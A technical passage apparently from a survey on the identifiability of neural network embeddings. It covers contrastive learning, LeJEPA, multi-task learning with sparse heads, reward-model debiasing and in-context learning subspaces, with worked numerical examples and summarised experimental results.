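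Scaling embeddings to length one removes most of the remaining freedom. If two such models make the same predictions, the matrix A that relates them must map each embedding to another unit vector. Each embedding therefore gives one equation for AᵀA, which has m(m + 1)/2 free entries because it is symmetric. With enough varied embeddings (at least 8,256 when m is 128), the only solution is the identity matrix, so A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Using one network for both f and g has the same effect, even without unit length. A and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ must then act identically on the differences between embeddings, and since these differences span all m dimensions, the two matrices are equal.

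Rotations preserve distances and angles, so the predictions of these models determine cosine similarities and nearest neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be invariant only to changes that leave the predictions the same. By that criterion, linear CKA is a better measure for these models than mean CCA.

These results apply to the vectors that enter the loss. After training, practitioners often discard the last few layers of a contrastive network because the hidden representation below them works better on new tasks (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*). The linear identifiability theorem doesn't cover that hidden representation.

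### Recovering the hidden factors

Two networks can agree with each other without either one recovering the factors that generated the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that contrastive learning does recover them, up to a rotation, if the following assumptions hold:

- Each observation comes from a vector u of m hidden factors with length one, and different factors always produce different observations.
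- All directions of u are equally common.
- The factors u⁺ of a match have a density proportional to exp(κ u·u⁺). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It is centred on u and spreads equally in every direction, and a larger κ means closer matches.
- The network is flexible enough to reach the optimum, and the number of candidates grows without limit.

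Write h(u) for the embedding of the observation with factors u. The argument has three steps.

1. As the number of candidates grows, InfoNCE approaches (up to a constant) the cross-entropy between the true distribution of a match's factors and the distribution that the scores imply, which is proportional to exp(h(u)·h(u⁺)/τ).

2. At the minimum the two distributions are equal. If the network can adjust the common length of its embeddings, this gives h(u)·h(u⁺) = τκ u·u⁺ for all factors, so the network preserves inner products up to a constant.

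3. A map that preserves all inner products on the sphere is a rotation or reflection. To see this, take m perpendicular factor vectors. Their embeddings are also perpendicular and have equal lengths, and the coordinates of h(u) along these directions are the coordinates of u, up to the constant.

The linear identifiability theorem gives nearly the same result. Under these assumptions, the true probability that a candidate is the match is a softmax of κ u·u⁺. The data-generating process is therefore a model in the softmax family, with embedding u and unembedding κu⁺. A network that reaches the optimum makes the same predictions as this model, so a linear map must relate their embeddings.

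This also shows how much the result depends on the assumption about matches. Suppose someone describes the same data with different factors v, which are an invertible but nonlinear function of u. The photographs and their matches don't change, so the network still recovers u up to a rotation, but it doesn't recover v even up to a linear map. It recovers whichever coordinates make the log-ratio an inner product, and we can't tell from the data whether these are the factors we care about.

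Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for factors that fill a box, or any other convex region, instead of a sphere. The density of a match then falls off exponentially with its distance from u, and the loss uses the same distance in place of the inner product. The network recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map and a shift. For some distances, such as the city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, only the factors' order, signs and scale remain undetermined. This is because rotating the factors would generally change the distances between them. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart in city-block distance, but 1.41 apart after a 45° rotation.

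### Tests with broken assumptions

In simulations, the result holds under several violations of its assumptions. Zimmermann and colleagues generated ten factors, passed them through a random invertible network to make observations, and measured how much variance a linear regression between embeddings and factors explained. It explained 99.4% when every assumption held, compared with 67% for the raw observations. The percentage stayed above 98% when they changed the distribution of the matches or of the factors. It fell sharply only when the factors were more concentrated than the matches, because a random candidate is then as close to x as the match is.

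Recovering individual factors was harder. When factors lay in a box but neither the loss nor the encoder favored the box's axes, the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching coordinate was only 58% to 60%. On outlines of pedestrians from real video, a loss based on city-block distance scored 77% for frames 0.05 seconds apart, against 58% for one based on squared distance. The city-block loss is a better fit for natural video, where factors tend to change sparsely, with most almost still from one frame to the next.

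The most informative test used 250,000 rendered images of an object under a spotlight. Ten known factors set the object's position and rotation, the colours, and the position of the light.

| How matches differ from the input | Where the embeddings lie | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise in the factors | Box | 96.7% |
| Laplace noise in the factors | Box | 96.9% |
| Normal noise in the factors | Unit sphere | 65.7% |
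| Standard image augmentations | Unit sphere | 45.5% |

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning identifies the factors even when the theory's assumptions are severely violated. The last row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because more than half of the variance is missing. That row combines unit-length embeddings with augmentations (random changes such as crops and colour distortions), which is how people usually train contrastive image models.

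### What augmentations keep and remove

Augmentations differ from noise in the factors because they leave some properties of a photograph unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the hidden factors into content, which no augmentation changes, and style, which augmentations may change. A single augmentation may change only a few style factors. For example, a flip changes an object's position but not its colour. The factors needn't be independent, and content may influence style.

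Contrastive learning provably recovers the content up to an invertible map when the number of candidates is very large. Minimizing InfoNCE then amounts to giving matches the same embedding and spreading the embeddings out as evenly as possible. The first requirement excludes style, because an embedding that depended on a style factor would differ between a photograph and its augmented version. The second keeps the network from discarding content, because embeddings that merge different contents cover less of the space.

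This allows far more freedom than the rotation in Zimmermann and colleagues' result. In their model, every factor varies a little between matches, and the frequency of each difference sets a scale for distances between factor values. Content never varies between matches, so the pairs give no information about how far apart two contents are. A network could stretch some parts of the content space and compress others nonlinearly, and still satisfy both goals equally well. A linear probe might then fail to recover a property that the embedding fully determines.

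This doesn't contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which applies only to models with equal predictive distributions. If content is continuous and never changes, the ratio p(y | x)/p(y) is infinite for a true match and zero for a candidate with different content. Finite scores can't produce those values, so no model in the softmax family reaches the optimum, and there are no two optimal models to which the theorem could apply.

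If an augmentation randomises a factor, the optimal embedding contains no information about it beyond what the content reveals. More data or a larger network doesn't change this. For example, a network trained with random colour changes can't learn to distinguish two varieties of rose that differ only in colour. A probe for "yellow" may still do well on photographs of fruit, because the embedding identifies bananas and most bananas are yellow. But the probe would misclassify a green banana as yellow, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents colour.

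People choose augmentations by hand, which von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge is arguably a weak form of supervision. The choice determines which factors count as content. It may also explain why discarding the last layers helps, if earlier layers retain information that the loss removes from the final embedding.

A representation can retain all the information about content and style without separating them. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that an invertible map can mix changing factors (style) into the coordinates meant for unchanging ones (content). For example, a content factor c and a style factor s can both be recovered from the pair (c + s, s), but the first coordinate depends on style as well as content.

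A photograph and its caption form a different kind of pair, because a separate process generates each half. Daunhawer and colleagues studied the identifiability of such models in 2023. The optimal score implies a limit on what an image encoder can learn from captions. If each caption is as likely for one photograph as for another, the two photographs have the same log-ratios and, under the diversity condition, the same embeddings. A caption therefore works like an augmentation that changes everything it doesn't mention. If the lighting in a photograph doesn't affect which captions people write, the optimal image embedding contains no more information about it than can be inferred from what the captions describe.

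### From matching pairs to class labels

Reizinger and colleagues extend these results to ordinary classification. They start with DIET, a method that treats every training image as its own class and trains the network to identify the original image from an augmented version. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with one weight vector for each image.

Unlike Zimmermann and colleagues, they assume that the hidden factors form clusters. Each semantic class, such as "cat", has a centre v on the unit sphere, and the factors u of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around that centre, with the same κ for every class. The centres must be numerous and spread out enough, and different factors must produce different images.

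At the lowest possible loss, the weight vectors of all images in the same class are equal, even though the labels don't indicate which images share a class. If the weight vectors are constrained to length one, they match the class centres up to a rotation, and the embeddings match the hidden factors up to the same rotation and a uniform rescaling. Without this constraint, the embeddings match the factors up to a linear map.

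This is because, when all image labels are equally common, the data-generating process is again a model in the softmax family, with the class centres as unembeddings. The true probability of label i for an image with factors u is proportional to exp(κ v·u), where v is the centre of the class that image i belongs to. Using the semantic classes as labels, instead of giving each image its own label, leads to the same form apart from a bias for unequal class sizes, so a classifier at the optimum also recovers the factors up to a linear map.

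A network can learn from class labels how images vary within a class, because the small probabilities of the other classes carry this information. Suppose there are two factors and three classes, with class centres 120° apart on a circle and κ = 2. An image at the centre of the first class has probabilities of 90.9%, 4.5% and 4.5%. An image of the same class that lies 30° towards the second centre has probabilities of 82.8%, 14.6% and 2.6%. The three probabilities are enough to locate each image on the circle.

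With sharper classes, this signal almost vanishes. If κ is 20, the second image has a probability of about one in 33 million of belonging to the second class, and the image at the centre about one in ten trillion. A network would have to get this difference right to recover the factors, but doing so would barely reduce its loss. Real classes are often this distinct, so I would put little weight on exact optimality here without evidence from trained networks.

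Reizinger and colleagues report that networks recovered the factors in simulations that satisfied the assumptions. On DisLib, a collection of synthetic images with known factors, networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered them up to a linear map. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found that linear probes could read annotated properties from the embeddings. This is a weaker test because each probe checks only one direction of the embedding.

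The number of classes still limits how many dimensions the labels can determine. Giving every image its own label doesn't raise the limit, because images from the same class end up with the same weight vector.

### Learning without non-matching candidates

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a newer group of methods, learn to predict the embedding of one input from that of a related input, without a softmax or non-matching candidates. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pulls the embeddings of matches together and adds a penalty that pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. The penalty prevents collapse, as non-matching candidates do in InfoNCE.

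Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this recovers the hidden factors up to a rotation or reflection if the factors are independent Gaussians with equal variance and a match has the factors

u′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between matches. The embedding must also have as many dimensions as there are factors.

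The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of a Gaussian factor are less correlated between matches than linear ones. We can split each coordinate of the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance, w₁, w₂, w₃, …, add up to 1. Between matches, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. The whole coordinate has a correlation of w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, which is highest when w₁ is 1. With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.90, but one that is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of only 0.87. Since the variance of the embedding is fixed, maximising correlation is the same as minimising the distance between matches, so the optimal embedding is linear in the factors. Its coordinates must also be uncorrelated, so it can differ from the factors only by a rotation or reflection.

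Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the factors are independent, the noise within a matched pair is additive, and both members of the pair have the same distribution. If every optimal embedding with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates is linear in the factors, the factors must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most stable function of a factor is still monotonic but nonlinear.

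The guarantee also covers networks that only come close to the optimum. If the matching loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the embedding's covariance matrix is within ε of the identity, the mean squared distance between the embedding and some rotation of the factors is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11. With ρ = 0.99 it rises to 1.74, because when matches are nearly identical, even a strongly curved embedding increases the loss only slightly. Softmax models that are close to the optimum in KL divergence have no comparable guarantee.

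In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear regression on LeJEPA's embeddings explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the factors. InfoNCE's embeddings did as well with 16 factors, but with 128 they explained only 57%, less than the 74% explained by the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the fixed scale on which their version of InfoNCE measured distance. In high dimensions all the similarities rounded to zero, so the network received no gradient. A theorem about the optimum doesn't cover this failure, because it arises during optimisation.

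In experiments with a simulated two-joint robot arm, a linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the variance in the embeddings when the angles were sampled from a Gaussian. When the images came from an arm carrying out a task, it never explained more than about half. The arm and camera were the same in both cases, but an arm reaching for targets doesn't visit all positions evenly, and its two joints move at different rates.

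Even in the ideal case, the rotation mixes the individual factors. Independent component analysis can't undo it, because rotating independent Gaussian factors of equal variance gives another set of independent Gaussian factors. *DSReg* (2026) therefore treats recovering individual factors as a further goal that needs more than LeJEPA's objective. But Klindt and colleagues show that planning with the embeddings still leads to the same actions as planning with the true factors if the planning objective depends only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal.

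### Which assumptions can be checked?

Researchers can check on the network itself whether the candidates' unembeddings span all m dimensions and whether the embeddings have the distribution that the theory requires. For a LeJEPA model of ImageNet photographs, Klindt and colleagues measured the distance from the ideal Gaussian. It was 0.005 at the output where the penalty applies and 0.25 in the hidden representation below it. A true Gaussian sample of the same size had a distance of 0.00003.

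In simulations, the number of factors could also be inferred from the embeddings. With eight true factors, the effective number of dimensions that the embeddings used grew with embedding size up to eight and then stopped growing.

Passing these checks doesn't show that the network has recovered the factors. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral map, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. When it is applied to two Gaussian factors, its output is exactly Gaussian but isn't a linear function of the factors.

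The assumptions about the world are much harder to test. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that matches are spread equally in every direction, but Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can verify this without access to the true factors. The assumption is probably false for standard augmentations, because a random crop greatly changes an object's apparent size without changing its species. Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone can't reveal whether real factors are Gaussian. They argue that the factors that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian, but they describe this as an argument, not evidence.

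The assumption that data splits into content and style is easier to examine, at least for properties that people can label, because one can apply an augmentation and see whether the label still holds. It is also the assumption closest to how people train image models, but it supports the weakest conclusion, recovery up to an arbitrary invertible map.

When the true factors are unknown, researchers can still test whether linear probes can predict properties that people have annotated. Klindt and colleagues did this with ImageNet-X, which records how photographs vary in properties such as pose, background and colour. Linear probes on LeJEPA's embeddings averaged 68% accuracy over nine properties, compared with 50% for guessing, 55% for an untrained network and 59% to 66% for four other self-supervised models. But LeJEPA's accuracy was only 61% for pose and 59% for background. Replacing the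 linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points for every trained model. This suggests that the embeddings encode their information about these properties mostly linearly, although noise in the human annotations could hide a larger difference.

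## What do several tasks determine that one task does not?

The labels of a ten-class data set can determine at most nine dimensions of an embedding, however many examples the data set contains. Training one network on several tasks can raise this limit. In the usual design, all the tasks share the embedding f(x), and each task has its own head, a matrix W that turns the embedding into that task's outputs, W f(x). In a regression task, the output is the predicted value. In a two-class task, the head is a single vector w, and w·f(x) is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities.

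### How tasks add constraints

Suppose the embedding has three dimensions and a photograph's embedding is (2, −1, 1). The first task is to decide whether the photograph shows an animal, and its head is (1, 0, 0). The log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Every embedding with a first coordinate of 2 gives the same prediction, so this task leaves the other two coordinates open. Two more tasks close the gap:

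| Task | Head | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" | Embeddings that fit the tasks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal? | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 88% | (2, b, c) for any b and c |
| Outdoors? | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 73% | (2, −1, c) for any c |
| Daytime? | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 50% | (2, −1, 1) only |

If the third head were (2, 1, 0), the third task would add no information. That head is the sum of the first two, so its log-odds would always be the sum of theirs.

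The last column is for fixed heads, but a second network may have different ones. A network with the heads (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would make the same three predictions from the embedding (2, 1, 0). The three tasks therefore determine the embedding only up to an invertible linear map, as a single task with enough labels does.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove the general version. They assume that a true embedding f and true heads W generate the labels of every task, and they compare these with a network that has the embedding f′ and the heads W′. Their theorem has three conditions:

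- Different outputs W f(x) always mean different distributions of labels. (For classification, the outputs must therefore be log-ratios rather than logits.)
- The embeddings f(x) span all m dimensions.
- The heads of all the tasks together contain m linearly independent rows.

If the network's predictive distribution is correct for every input on almost every task, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) and W′ = W A. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero when tasks are drawn at random.

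The proof is the single-task proof without the logarithms. We stack m independent rows of the true heads into a matrix U and the network's matching rows into U′. Equal predictions mean U f(x) = U′ f′(x), so A is U⁻¹U′. The argument doesn't require f to be the true embedding, so it also applies to two trained networks that agree on all the tasks.

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches the same count for regression, which requires at least as many independent heads as hidden dimensions. A ten-class task can contribute up to nine independent rows, so 57 such tasks could in principle determine a 512-dimensional embedding.

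However, the tasks must really differ. Suppose thousands of ten-class tasks draw their classes from the same pool of 100. The log-ratio of two classes' probabilities differs only by a constant between tasks that contain both, so the heads together have at most 99 independent directions.

### Why sparse heads leave less freedom

More tasks can determine more dimensions of the embedding, but the unknown linear map remains. Lachapelle and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by assuming that each task depends on only a few of the true embedding's coordinates, which they call factors. They call a network's embedding disentangled if each of its coordinates is a non-zero multiple of a different factor, which leaves only the order and scale of the factors unknown.

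An object has two factors, size and hue, with values 3 and 1, and there is one task for predicting each factor. The table gives four embeddings of the object and the heads required to predict size and hue correctly from each embedding.

| Coordinates | Embedding | Size head | Hue head | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, hue | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Hue, twice the size | (1, 6) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 2 |
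| Size plus hue, hue | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Size and hue, rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 4 |

All four make identical predictions. The rotation spreads each factor over both coordinates, so each head needs both to recover a single factor. Reordering and rescaling are the only changes that keep the number of non-zero weights at two.

The paper's main theorem extends this to any number of factors. Suppose a network minimises the expected loss over all tasks, and no head uses more coordinates than the number of factors its task depends on. If the tasks are varied enough, the embedding must be disentangled. This also holds under the weaker constraint that the heads use no more coordinates on average than the true heads do.

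The proof starts from the linear map and shows that it can't mix factors.

1. Since W′ = W A, the network's weight on coordinate j is a combination of the true weights, with column j of A as the coefficients. Let Nⱼ be the set of factors with a non-zero entry in that column.

2. If a task depends on any factor in Nⱼ, its head in the network uses coordinate j. The only exception would be an exact cancellation between weights, which has probability zero if the weights vary continuously.

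3. Because A is invertible, we can renumber the coordinates so that Nⱼ contains factor j for every j. Every task that depends on factor j then uses coordinate j, so the network's heads use at least as many coordinates as the true heads.

4. The constraint doesn't allow them to use more. A task that doesn't depend on factor j therefore can't use coordinate j, which means that Nⱼ contains none of that task's factors. If the tasks without factor j together involve all the other factors, only j itself is left in Nⱼ.

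### Which tasks the theorem needs

The last step assumes that, for any two factors, each has at least one task that depends on it but not on the other.

Suppose that some tasks depend on size alone and others on both size and hue, but none on hue alone. A network could then replace its hue coordinate with hue minus size and still make the same predictions, with heads as sparse as the true ones. For example, if a task's target is 2 × size + 3 × hue, the head can compute it as 5 × size + 3 × (hue − size), which also has two non-zero weights.

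Lachapelle and colleagues show that enough random tasks will usually meet the condition. If each of T tasks involves each of the m factors with probability p, independently, the chance of failure is at most m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ. With six factors and p = ½, this bound is 0.5% for 30 tasks. With 512 factors and p = 1%, lowering the bound to 1% takes about 1,700 tasks. Very sparse tasks make each head simpler, but more of them are needed to separate every pair of factors.

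The weights must also vary among tasks that depend on the same factors. In a counterexample from the paper, three tasks have the fixed heads (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which include the right sets of factors. But a matrix A with no zero entries can turn these heads into (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each head still has two non-zero weights, although every coordinate of the new embedding mixes factors. A further task with the head (1, 2, 0) would reveal this mixing, because the same matrix turns it into (1, 1, 5), which has three non-zero weights. The theorem excludes such coincidences by assuming infinitely many tasks with continuously varying weights.

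In return, the multi-task guarantee assumes very little about the factors. They can be strongly correlated, whereas the guarantees for contrastive learning and LeJEPA hold only for particular distributions. The factors also have to describe only what the tasks depend on, not everything in the image.

### Training with sparse heads

The theorem's constraint is impractical because nobody knows how many factors each task involves, and counting non-zero weights makes the optimisation intractable. Lachapelle and colleagues replace it with the Lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero. Training is bi-level. The inner optimisation holds the embedding fixed and fits each task's head with the penalty. The outer one adjusts the embedding to reduce the loss, taking into account how the fitted heads would change.

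The network could reduce the penalty without changing its predictions by doubling its embeddings and halving its head weights. Batch normalisation at the last layer prevents this by fixing the scale of each coordinate.

They tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with six known factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Each task was to predict a random weighted sum of some of the factors from 50 images, with each factor having a 50% chance of being included. They scored the result with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation when each coordinate is paired with a different factor, using the pairing that gives the highest average.

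| Heads | Correlation between factors | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.63 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ridge (penalty on squared weights) | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Lasso | 0.9 | 0.96 |

In all these networks, a linear regression on the embedding predicted the factors well. The mean CCA between embedding and factors would therefore be high in every row, because invertible linear maps don't change it. The networks differ in whether individual coordinates correspond to individual factors. Correlated factors can inflate the MCC, because a mixture of two correlated factors correlates with both. Rows with different correlations therefore aren't directly comparable, but Lachapelle and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure of disentanglement. They also applied linear independent component analysis to the ridge embeddings. It performed much worse when the factors were strongly correlated,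 as expected, since it assumes independence.

They then broke the assumption about sets of factors. When the factors were in fixed pairs and each task used both members of a pair or neither, the MCC stayed reasonably high. When every task used all six factors, the Lasso did poorly, worse than even the ridge penalty. Exact zeros did not matter much. Weights drawn from a Laplace distribution, which are often small but never exactly zero, gave results almost as good as those from truly sparse tasks.

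The Lasso scores in the table are for the best penalty strength, but Lachapelle and colleagues note that this strength can't be identified from the loss on held-out data. Disentangled and mixed embeddings can fit the data equally well, so someone who doesn't know the true factors needs another criterion for choosing it.

The choice of coordinates matters when a new task has few examples. In a simulation with 100 factors, of which five affected the label, a Lasso regression on the true factors explained more than half of the variance after 25 examples. The same regression on a rotated copy of the factors explained almost none, and it needed 150 examples to match what the first achieved with 50. Ridge regression, which treats all rotations alike, performed equally well on both. The advantage of the true factors under Lasso also shrank as more of them affected the label.

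### When the number of factors is unknown

Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. If it has more, and sparsity is the only constraint, the embedding may split or duplicate a factor. Suppose two coordinates both equal an object's size. The Lasso penalty is the same whether a head puts a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each.

*Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) adds a second penalty, which is lower when tasks use the same coordinates. This penalty is the entropy of the coordinates' shares of the total weight across tasks. If two tasks use separate copies of size, each copy gets half the weight and the entropy is 0.69, but if both use the same copy, the entropy is 0. The paper proves that in an idealised setting with independent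 factors, sparsity and sharing together are enough to recover each factor up to a possibly nonlinear transformation of that factor alone.

In one experiment, they trained networks with six coordinates on images with three relevant factors. They measured DCI, which has a maximum of 100 and is high when each coordinate predicts only one factor. It was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the sparsity penalty alone and 98.8 with both the sparsity and sharing penalties. When the sharing penalty was too strong, the tasks used too few coordinates and the factors merged. The method worked even though all the tasks shared a factor and so didn't meet Lachapelle and colleagues' condition on sets of factors. That condition is sufficient for disentanglement, but evidently not always necessary in practice.

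Fumero and colleagues also compared networks with and without the two penalties on four collections of images with known factors.

| Images | Accuracy without and with penalties | DCI without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 94.4%, 95.8% | 16.6, 69.9 |
| 3D Shapes | 96.2%, 95.8% | 44.4, 87.7 |
| SmallNORB | 96.1%, 95.6% | 16.5, 55.8 |
| Cars | 99.8%, 99.8% | 60.5, 92.3 |

The organisation of the embedding changes a great deal but accuracy hardly does, so someone selecting networks by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the disentangled ones.

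The difference can show up on data from a new source. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, the penalised network and an ordinary one were both 93.2% accurate on images from the training hospitals. On test images from a new hospital, the penalised network was 74.1% accurate and the ordinary one was 70.3% accurate. This is evidence that the penalties are useful, but not that the network found true factors. Fumero and colleagues say that the assumptions of their theorem are probably false for real data, and that a single set of true factors may not exist there.

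### Labelers and prompts as tasks

A "task" in these theorems can be any source of labels with its own head. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each human labeler as a task. A reward model learns from people's judgments to score a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to score highly. The reward model may learn to favor features that people didn't mean to reward, such as length or agreement with the user.

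Ng and colleagues assume that each labeler's score is a linear function of some subset of hidden factors. If the first labeler's scores depend on factors 1 to 4 and the second's on factors 3 to 5, the two share factors 3 and 4. Their theorem adapts Lachapelle and colleagues' assumptions to recover only the shared factors, up to an invertible map. It doesn't need the condition on sets of factors because it doesn't separate the shared factors from each other.

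The shared factors are the intended ones only if every intended factor influences every labeler and no unintended factor influences every labeler. The second condition is implausible for the best-known biases. If all labelers are somewhat swayed by length, then length is a shared factor, and the theorem provides no way to remove it. The theorem also requires as many independent heads as hidden factors, which for text could mean a very large number of labelers.

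Their experiments don't test this theorem, but an easier case in which the unwanted feature is known and recorded. For a bias towards agreeing with the user, the method's lowest accuracy across test sets with different amounts of bias was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. For a bias towards certain concepts in product reviews, it was 0.60, compared with 0.31. Random scores achieved 0.49 in both cases, so even the better model was only moderately accurate at its worst.

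*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that a language model infers from examples in its prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Its theory concerns linear regression tasks whose weight vectors all lie in an unknown r-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. For each task, averaging input times label and correcting for the known covariance of the inputs gives one vector in that subspace. The vectors from r linearly independent tasks span the subspace, leaving only a rotation of the coordinates within it undetermined. Averaging over all tasks without recording which task each example came from gives no information about the subspace, because the tasks' weights average to zero.

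They then looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, a language model whose hidden representations have 4,096 dimensions. Using 34 relations with 12 examples per prompt, they found the 73 directions in layer 30 that varied most strongly with the correct answers. The model was 66.0% accurate with intact prompts and 40.0% accurate when the labels in the prompt were shuffled. Copying only the 73-dimensional part of the hidden representation from the intact run into the shuffled run raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of the gap.

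In a related test, they inserted the representation of a different relation. The model's answers matched the inserted relation in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, but in only 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size.

These interventions are good evidence that a small part of the hidden representation carries most of the recoverable information about the task. They are weaker evidence for identifiability, because the theorem is about regression weights, not hidden layers, and the researchers didn't compare the subspaces of separately trained models. Tang and colleagues say that their results don't imply that the model's whole computation is low-dimensional.

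### What a real set of tasks leaves open

All the theorems depend on the number of independent heads, and a set of real tasks may have fewer of these than the number of tasks suggests. For example, people label photographs mostly by what they show, so a network might learn a hundred such tasks without one that depends on the direction of the light. Its predictions then don't determine how, or whether, its embedding represents that direction. Determining this would require a task whose labels depend on the light, and more photographs for the existing tasks wouldn't help.

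Even if the heads cover every direction, only a few tasks may determine a particular one. Suppose 99 of 100 tasks have the head (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Exactly equal predictions still determine both coordinates up to a linear map. But a network learns from finite, noisy data, and only one task in a hundred provides any information about the second coordinate. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) shows, for several standard models, that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the covariance of the heads across tasks governs how fast the shared subspace can be learned. In this example, the average of each head multiplied by its own transpose has eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.01. The smaller eigenvalue limits the speed of learning, and adding more tasks with the head (1, 0) would reduce it further.

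Sparsity raises a different problem, because it is an assumption about the world that the fitted heads can't confirm. Suppose two tasks both depend on size and hue, with true heads (1, 1) and (1, 2). A network could use the coordinates size + hue and size + 2 × hue, which would make its heads (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are sparser than the true heads, so a sparsity penalty would favour them, but each coordinate corresponds to a task instead of a factor. With many varied tasks, no choice of coordinates can simplify all the heads in this way. With only a few tasks, a researcher can't tell from sparse heads whether the network has found the factors behind the images or given each task its own coordinate.

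## Can nearly identical predictions come from very different embeddings?

The linear identifiability theorem assumes that two networks make exactly equal predictions, which separately trained networks almost never do. To apply it to real networks, we would need a version in which nearly equal predictions imply that a linear map approximately turns one network's embeddings into the other's.

Very different embeddings can produce nearly identical predictions when closeness is measured by KL divergence. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) first reported, in the workshop paper *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, that models with similar and nearly optimal losses can have highly dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) then proved that if embeddings have m ≥ 2 dimensions and there are at least m + 1 labels, then for any ε > 0 there are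 two models in the softmax family whose KL divergence is at most ε, although no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The embeddings can stay fixed as ε shrinks, because only the unembeddings have to change, so the error of the best linear fit between the two sets of embeddings doesn't shrink.

The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that most close pairs are like this. For example, adding a little noise to a model's embeddings gives a second model that is close in KL divergence, and a linear map very nearly relates the two models' embeddings. Still, however strict a threshold we set on the KL divergence, some pairs below it have very different embeddings, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar embeddings.

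### Four labels on a circle

As a small example, suppose m = 2 and the labels are cat, dog, truck and ship, all equally common. Their unembeddings are vectors of length r at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each photograph's embedding is a vector of length 1 in the same direction as its label's unembedding.

In a second model, dog and truck trade places, and their photographs move with them.

| Photograph | Embedding in the original model | Embedding in the swapped model |
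|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models satisfy the diversity condition, but no linear map relates them. The cat and truck embeddings add up to zero in the original model but to (1, 1) in the swapped model, and a linear map always sends zero to zero.

To find the KL divergence, take a photograph of a cat. In the original model its logits are r for cat, 0 for dog, −r for truck and 0 for ship, so the softmax divides by Z = e^r + 2 + e^−r. The swapped model has the same Z, but dog now has the logit −r and truck has 0. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is therefore r for dog, −r for truck, and zero for the other two labels. Weighting these by the original model's probabilities, which are 1/Z for dog and e^−r/Z for truck, gives

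KL = r(1 − e^−r) / (e^r + 2 + e^−r).

The other three kinds of photograph give the same value, and so does the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

The canonical correlations don't depend on r. In both models, the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for cats and ships and −1 for dogs and trucks, so one correlation is 1. The sum of the coordinates separates cats and dogs from trucks and ships in the original model, but cats and trucks from dogs and ships in the swapped one. These two groupings are uncorrelated, so the other correlation is 0 and the mean CCA is 0.5.

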